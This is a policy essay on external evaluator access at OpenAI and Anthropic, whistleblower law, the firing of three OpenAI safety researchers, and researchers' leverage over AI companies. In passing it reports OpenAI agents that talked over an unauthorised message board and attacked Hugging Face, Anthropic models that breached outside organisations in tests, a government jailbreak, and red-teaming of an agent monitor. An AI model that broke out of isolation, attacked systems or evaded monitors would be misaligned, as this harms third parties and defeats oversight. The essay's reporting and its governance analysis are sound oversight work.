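Companies still set most of the terms. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results, as the post itself disclosed (METR, 2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice asks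 for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

Government testers can also struggle to verify a company's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

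### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what its agents had done when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to work at OpenAI's offices for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they worked there for six days in total.

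The team received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Reading one message or file a minute would take about 146 eight-hour days, so the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

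OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, and the agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a separate post by Greenblatt (2026), says the inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had broken in, or whether the planned fixes would be enough. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued in July that a full investigation, which might take weeks or months, should trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess the fixes.

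OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. But METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. The narrow scope therefore limited what the public learned more than the redactions did.

METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It has other income, with about $71 million in commitments raised in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, but it cannot buy access to unreleased models elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected their judgement while they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. METR made a similar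 admission about an earlier assessment of several companies, writing in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that nobody should call the work independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the researchers back. Others were glad to have more than OpenAI's own account. Both reactions are reasonable. The inquiry produced facts that OpenAI might not have published alone, but a regulator could not learn from it whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

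### The agreements of October 2026

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

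Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the removed material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. That week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. An unnamed source said Anthropic had since become more open in the talks.

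A week later OpenAI described a pilot in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Hindustan Times under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

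| | Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI's monitoring pilot | Anthropic's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free model access | METR's policy is to take no fee | METR's policy is to take no fee |
| People and time | Three people, six days on site | Two people, three weeks | Six people with continuing access |
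| Main limit | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour | The monitoring system only | No customer data, privileged information or architecture |
| Who controlled publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI redacted some findings | METR, subject to narrow redactions |

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. METR's access resembles a bank inspector's more than its authority does, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or negotiate what the regulator may inspect. Anthropic invited METR, and a company that dislikes METR's findings can choose another evaluator next time.

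Companies do have some reason to be careful. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026, although the key worked only for public models and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. To reduce the risk, METR restricts logins to approved devices and lets researchers see only transcripts from models they have permission to study (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

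### From non-disparagement to a "Right to Warn"

A confidentiality agreement protects particular information, but a non-disparagement agreement can stop a former employee from criticising the company even when she relies only on public facts. OpenAI's exit agreements included non-disparagement terms until May 2024, and former employees could lose their shares. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company.

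In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to prohibit or punish criticism about risks
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
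- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. But without it, managers could ignore a warning and keep the public from hearing about it.

That July, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy offered few specific protections and noted that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Most OpenAI employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does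 not forbid, and their protection depends mostly on legislation.

### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
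|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of EU law | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security flaw that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
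| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague responsible for such problems | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Federal officials, Congress or the employer |
| Remedy for retaliation | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit, with reinstatement and double back pay |

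Many whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a broken rule, but AI researchers often worry about things that no law prohibits. For example, an employee may think it reckless for her company to plan a model whose reasoning nobody can read, and still struggle to name a law this would break.

SB 53 partly fills this gap because it protects reports of danger as well as reports of violations. But the danger has to meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, and an engineer outside the safety teams may have no protection for reporting it. Transformer notes that the vetoed SB 1047 defined employees more broadly and set lower thresholds for what they could disclose. California's general whistleblower law covers other workers, but only if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law.

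To be protected, European workers would have to connect the danger to a breach of EU law. That may be possible at the largest developers, because the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce severe risks. The directive also covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, but it is less useful to an engineer in San Francisco because European national courts enforce it. The federal act, which Congress has not passed, would do most to close the gap because the danger would not have to be illegal or meet a fixed threshold of harm.

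Even the federal act would not protect an employee simply for talking to METR, which is neither her employer nor a public authority. The "Right to Warn" letter called for a channel to an independent expert organisation, but legislators left it out. Staff who talk to evaluators therefore rely on their employer's permission, and it may be unclear how much that permission covers.

### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

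OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. All three had co-written a 2025 paper, led by Korbak and Balesni, which argued that companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought.

The three say they spent their last months at the company warning that new model designs could make this reasoning harder to monitor. That summer Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it before he shared a version with Greenblatt that left out company secrets.

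On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, a messaging app. Some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

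By the researchers' account, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put nothing in writing.

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni wrote that the company said he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied doing so, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
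- Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

The three fired safety researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In an open letter, they also denied being The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt also denies leaking. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests (Business Standard's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026)).

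OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a breach of trust that went beyond the events in their letter. The company denied ever firing anyone, including them, for raising concerns, and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. According to Cadena 3's *Investigadores de OpenAI despedidos rechazan acusaciones y advierten sobre un efecto paralizante*, a spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also told the *Journal* that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

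Neither side has made public enough evidence to settle the dispute. Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, whether any of it reached Greenblatt or METR, or who spoke to The Information. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at once. But a single leak investigation that found different violations could also explain the simultaneous firings. OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep its evidence private. The disappearing messages might have helped either side, by showing a leak or by showing that the researchers had been careful.

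A lawsuit under SB 53 might produce more evidence. The researchers would first have to show that their reports qualified for protection and contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Warnings to executives could qualify if they concerned a catastrophic risk, but conversations with Greenblatt could not.

### Are colleagues now afraid to speak?

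Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The evidence for this comes from people in a dispute with the company. No current employee has confirmed it publicly under their own name, though frightened employees would be unlikely to do so. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations, but that doesn't show whether they have become more guarded.

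Whether or not OpenAI acted fairly, an employee who can't tell what the three did wrong is safest telling evaluators less. An evaluator may then receive every document the contract promises but not hear the offhand remark that would have shown which ones mattered.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. On 9 October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had not ended its relationship with METR by 22 October, when it announced the monitoring pilot. METR has since hired Greenblatt. When news of the firings broke, Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had promised to send OpenAI a "demand for transparency".

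### A rule for talking to evaluators

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's agreement suggests starting with a rule that staff may share anything except information on a short written list. An employee who isn't sure whether something is on the list could ask a named person and keep a record of the answer.

The rule should also specify a channel. Companies can fairly object to disappearing messages on personal phones, but staff will be cautious if managers can read every conversation. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. For written messages, an outside custodian could keep the records and open them only for a specific leak investigation. Before dismissing someone over such contact, a company could be required to put the allegation in writing and let someone outside the employee's management chain review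 it. This would let other employees learn what they must avoid, though it would not protect a deliberate leaker.

Outside evaluations need separate terms for publication. METR has asked for timely reports that disclose redactions and limits on access. If a company redacts evidence of a serious danger, the evaluator should be able to show that evidence to a regulator in confidence. Otherwise the public might learn that something was redacted, but nobody with the power to act would see the evidence.

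Such a rule would still leave some things hidden. Legal privilege could cover parts of an incident investigation that lawyers directed, and the excluded customer data might show whom an agent had harmed. The most important exclusion is model architecture, because Balesni and his colleagues were worried about the design of future models. METR can test whether people can follow an existing model's reasoning, but under Anthropic's terms it could not examine the design of a planned model. A company could instead answer a narrower question, such as how much reasoning the new model will be able to do without writing anything down. Evaluators would have to take the company's word until they could test the model, unless a regulator had the power to inspect the design.

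## When have AI researchers changed a decision?

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Almost immediately, the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that a few elite researchers had "extraordinary influence" inside OpenAI and other leading companies. These can both be true, because a company may fear losing some employees but not others. But together they make it hard to tell whether Leung correctly predicted in 2019 that researchers would lose influence. One way to check is to compare what decision-makers did before and after researchers made particular demands.

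| Case | Demand | Before | After | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Dragonfly, 2018 | Google should drop a censored search engine for China | Google was building it | Google largely stopped work on it | Politicians and human rights groups also objected |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training larger models | Companies were racing to build them | No leading company announced a pause | None needed |
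| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Governments should make the risk a global priority | British ministers stressed innovation | Britain held an international safety summit | ChatGPT had already caught ministers' attention |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | American support for tools to slow AI worldwide | No known programme to build them | Two companies endorsed the idea, but there was still no known programme | The attack on Hugging Face |
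| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | A pause in development | Anthropic had no resident outside evaluators | Anthropic admitted some and carried on building models | Its chief executive already favoured a coordinated slowdown |
| Staff pressure at OpenAI, 2026 | Support for regulation | OpenAI resisted regulation | It backed bills in Illinois and California | Voters had turned against AI |

Dragonfly, Google's planned search engine for China, would have left out results on human rights, democracy and other subjects that China censors. According to Leung, Google's privacy team discovered that the project was using searches stored from a Chinese website. Nobody had told the team, which objected that this probably broke Chinese law. Managers then moved several groups of engineers to other work. Amnesty International and the US government were also criticising Google, but the privacy team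 had identified a specific legal problem that managers had to solve. Leung thought this success and the protest against Project Maven might prove to be anomalies.

### Two statements in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so the letter was probably not the reason. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

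Such a pause would have been costly for any company that accepted it alone. Most of the best-known signatories did not work at these companies, so they could not threaten to quit.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was easy to sign because it didn't commit anyone to a specific action, but for the same reason it is hard to tell whether anyone acted on it.

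About a week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising the potential for catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models. This was a considerable change for Britain, where ministers had published a "pro-innovation" plan with no new regulator in March. But they had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and Sunak had met the heads of the three companies six days before the statement appeared. The statement probably made it easier for ministers to talk about extinction in public, but Britain might well have held some kind of summit anyway.

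### *Pacing the Frontier*

The next big letter came from staff at AI companies. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and 1,293 soon afterwards (Financial Express, *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*).

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. These would presumably include ways to check that competitors had slowed down too.

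This request was much milder than the one in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one, and that they did not spell out any threat to human survival. People who were unsure about either could therefore sign, and so could senior managers. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their names made the letter harder to dismiss, but an executive who signs a request to the government is not necessarily giving in to his staff.

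OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the letter the day it appeared, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist had signed. Since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter so quickly, they probably agreed with it already. Staff may have persuaded them earlier, as Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* adds that he had discussed pacing tools with the White House and wanted the government to control them. This is some evidence that researchers affected what OpenAI asked for in Washington, though Altman did not say who had convinced whom.

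The letter's effect on the government is harder to find. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Mint's *A rogue hack and China at the door* describes the panic that followed in Washington. Within days, members of the House introduced a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a way for the government to shut down their models. A week before OpenAI's disclosure, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Officials therefore had plenty of reasons to think about controls before the employees wrote to them.

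The letter may have mattered more to other employees. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, signed partly because it would establish "common knowledge". An employee who worries privately may assume that her colleagues do not. After July, she could see hundreds of names from her own company and its competitors, and she knew that the signatories were aware of one another. That makes it less risky to support the next person who speaks out.

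### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", Axios reported. He wanted a pause in development to keep companies from building systems that escaped their control. Coxon was little known outside Anthropic, and the company could have replaced one researcher without changing anything. His influence came from the attention his post received and from colleagues who endorsed his concerns while they still worked at the company.

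The public response was unusually large. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligent AI, had arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six came. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

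On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, while Musk posted that "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

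The timing suggests that Coxon had some effect. But Amodei had said in January that he would support an enforceable pause, and he had signed the July letter. Pachocki's warning against scaling at full speed had appeared two days before Coxon resigned. Anthropic's own models had breached outside organisations during tests, which gave Amodei another reason to write. He would probably have published something similar that autumn anyway. Coxon may have made him do it sooner, or commit Anthropic to more.

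As a result of the commitment, Anthropic gave six METR employees continuing access to its internal systems in October, which outsiders had not had before. If Coxon's resignation contributed to that, he had some influence on the decision, although he got far less than he had asked for.

Executives may also call for a slowdown because it suits them. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which opposes monopolies, says many people sincerely hold these views about safety. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to competition from cheaper models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Mozilla estimated in September that such models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones.

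Amodei's call for global cooperation may be sincere, but it may also have a commercial motive, because a slowdown that also applied to Chinese developers could protect the leading companies' position.

Mowshowitz rejects the idea that the warnings are marketing. He argues that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can talk about it. This is a good reason to believe people like Coxon, but a weaker one to believe chief executives, who can speak whenever they like.

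### What the government did

The US government did not agree to slow down. On the day Coxon announced his departure, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause and said if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". After his summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump invited Amodei to a private dinner, according to Mowshowitz's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*. Trump had said he would argue for pressing on and winning, and afterwards he told reporters that Amodei "agrees with everyone".

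The White House accord that companies signed on 29 September is 308 words long and leaves them largely to monitor themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior safety job at OpenAI, told reporters that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". VandeHei and Allen's *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026) reported that by 20 October the leading companies were setting up a national structure to govern themselves. The employees had asked for an international effort with government support. The talks with China that the United States announced in September came closer to that request, but set no limit on the speed of AI development.

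Some legislators became more interested. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that "a little oversight" would be appropriate and mentioned transparency and outside audits. But by early December researchers had only helped put a slowdown on the agenda; it had not become law.

### Why companies listen to scarce staff

AI companies were short of talent in 2019, and Leung wrote that this made researchers valuable and helped them put pressure on companies and the state. She expected the shortage to ease as more people trained in AI, companies concentrated on products and governments restricted research. Seven years later, companies were still competing fiercely for the best researchers, so she seems to have underestimated how long this leverage would last.

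Researchers' influence comes from the cost of losing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher is worth $10 million a year to her company and her best available replacement $4 million. If she leaves, the company loses $6 million. If a competitor hires her and takes $3 million of the company's business, the total loss is $9 million. To keep her, the company would adopt a safety policy that costs $5 million, but not one that costs $50 million. If six such researchers would all leave unless it adopted the $50 million policy, refusing would cost the company $54 million, so it would adopt the policy.

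That explains why collective action matters even for people who are each very valuable, and why their motives matter too. If a pay rise would satisfy the six researchers, the company might find that cheaper than changing its policy.

Pay for the most sought-after researchers has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. In January 2026 several employees left the start-up Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, 2026). Noam Shazeer later moved from Google to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from Google to Anthropic (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

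These moves are good evidence that top researchers have other options, but not that they use those options to demand safety. Many also want money, computing power and a say in what their company builds. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI. The July signatories wanted governments to be able to slow down similar work.

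Researchers within an AI company also have different amounts of leverage. A researcher who makes models more capable brings in revenue and is expensive to lose to a competitor. A safety researcher may have equally rare skills, but the company may lose less business if she leaves. The three people OpenAI fired worked on safety. They would have been better protected if the company had expected its most valuable model builders to leave with them.

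### Did researchers change OpenAI's policy?

Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with legislators in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Greg Brockman also cancelled his planned second gift to Leading the Future.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, welcoming internal debate but saying that the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how fast that was advancing. Other people close to the companies said that executives had adapted to safety incidents and a public backlash, and that once executives expected some regulation to pass, they had more reason to shape it than to fight it.

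All three explanations could be true, and the staff have a reason to exaggerate their part. Their account is most convincing for the donation, because employees are known to have objected to it directly, although public opinion might have been enough on its own. Internal messages in which executives discussed the risk of researchers leaving would be better evidence for the state bills.

The change was also incomplete. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in September that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI while Leading the Future, which had kept his first $25 million, spent millions on candidates who opposed restrictions. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance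 accused some industry leaders of giving "lip service" to regulation because they knew what the public wanted.

Researchers who change their employer's position can weaken its influence over government. Curi reports that policymakers were frustrated with companies that opposed a proposal at one point and supported it at another. A person close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. If the first view is common in Washington, researchers who win OpenAI's support for a policy may find that it helps them less in Congress.

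### Could automation end this leverage?

Some top researchers think their bargaining power will not last, because AI may take over more of the work of building new models. OpenAI said in September that it had already built an "automated research intern". In the invented example, if AI raised the value of the best replacement from $4 million to $9 million and competitors no longer gained much by hiring the researcher, her departure would cost the company only about $1 million. More than 50 people would then have to threaten to leave before the company accepted the $50 million policy.

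Automation could instead make a few people more valuable. Someone would still have to decide which research to pursue and check whether the results are safe, and a company may trust only a handful of employees to do that. Those few employees would have considerable leverage, but managers could choose people who agreed with management.

The July signatories asked for a way to slow the automation that threatens their own bargaining power. That gives them a personal interest in the policy, although it does not make their warning wrong. The threat also means they may have less time to obtain binding rules than their present influence suggests.

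### Scoring the 2019 predictions

Leung made three main predictions, but each contains claims that the evidence supports to different degrees.

| Prediction | Score by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state will use tools such as export controls on AI companies | Correct |
| Such controls will have limited effect on software | Undetermined |
| The state will restrict researchers' movement and publications more | Undetermined |
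| Companies will split over whether to work with the state | Partly correct |
| Researchers will lose influence over military contracts | Correct so far |
| Researchers will lose influence over company safety policy | Probably wrong so far |
| Researchers will lose influence over legislation | Undetermined |

Leung's first prediction came true when the Trump administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The White House later asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Leung also expected companies and researchers to object. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), security experts warned that the action against Anthropic would discourage American companies from building tools for defenders.

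Leung thought the controls would work poorly because software is easy to copy, as it was in the dispute over encryption. Officials could stop people from using Fable because it ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off. They couldn't do this with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as the leading American ones. How well controls work will therefore depend partly on whether the best models stay on their developers' servers. It is harder to judge whether Leung was right about restrictions on researchers themselves. The government kept foreigners from using some models, but that is different from refusing visas or screening papers before publication, which she also had in mind.

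Leung correctly expected companies to split over military work, but was only partly right that famous firms would refuse it and less visible contractors would take it. Anduril, a defence company, started working on Project Maven after Google withdrew. But by 2026 Google and OpenAI were willing to supply the Pentagon, and Anthropic's dispute with it was mainly over the terms.

Military work gives the clearest comparison of researchers' influence. Google's staff successfully opposed Maven in 2018, whereas the staff letter of February 2026 did not stop OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. These outcomes fit Leung's prediction, although the later campaign was much smaller. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal, so they still had some influence over military work.

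By contrast, researchers' influence on safety policy has grown. By autumn 2026, employees at competing companies had organised a joint letter that their employers endorsed, and they had probably helped to change OpenAI's position on regulation. Incidents and public opinion explain part of this change, and OpenAI's firings show that it can still dismiss staff it distrusts. But it would be hard to argue that researchers had less say over their companies' safety policies than in 2019.

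The evidence on legislation does not justify a score either way. Researchers helped shape several state laws, companies weakened some of them, and nobody knows what legislators would have passed without either group. There was also very little frontier AI legislation in 2019 to compare these laws with.

Leung set no date for the decline she predicted in researchers' influence. She wrote that AI researchers might be an exception, because they might prove unusually international and committed to a mission, and might become a coordinated political force. *Pacing the Frontier* looks like an early example of such coordination. Her prediction could still come true if companies stop competing for researchers or automate their work. A fair test would be whether OpenAI and Anthropic keep their new commitments after their most valuable employees become easier to replace.
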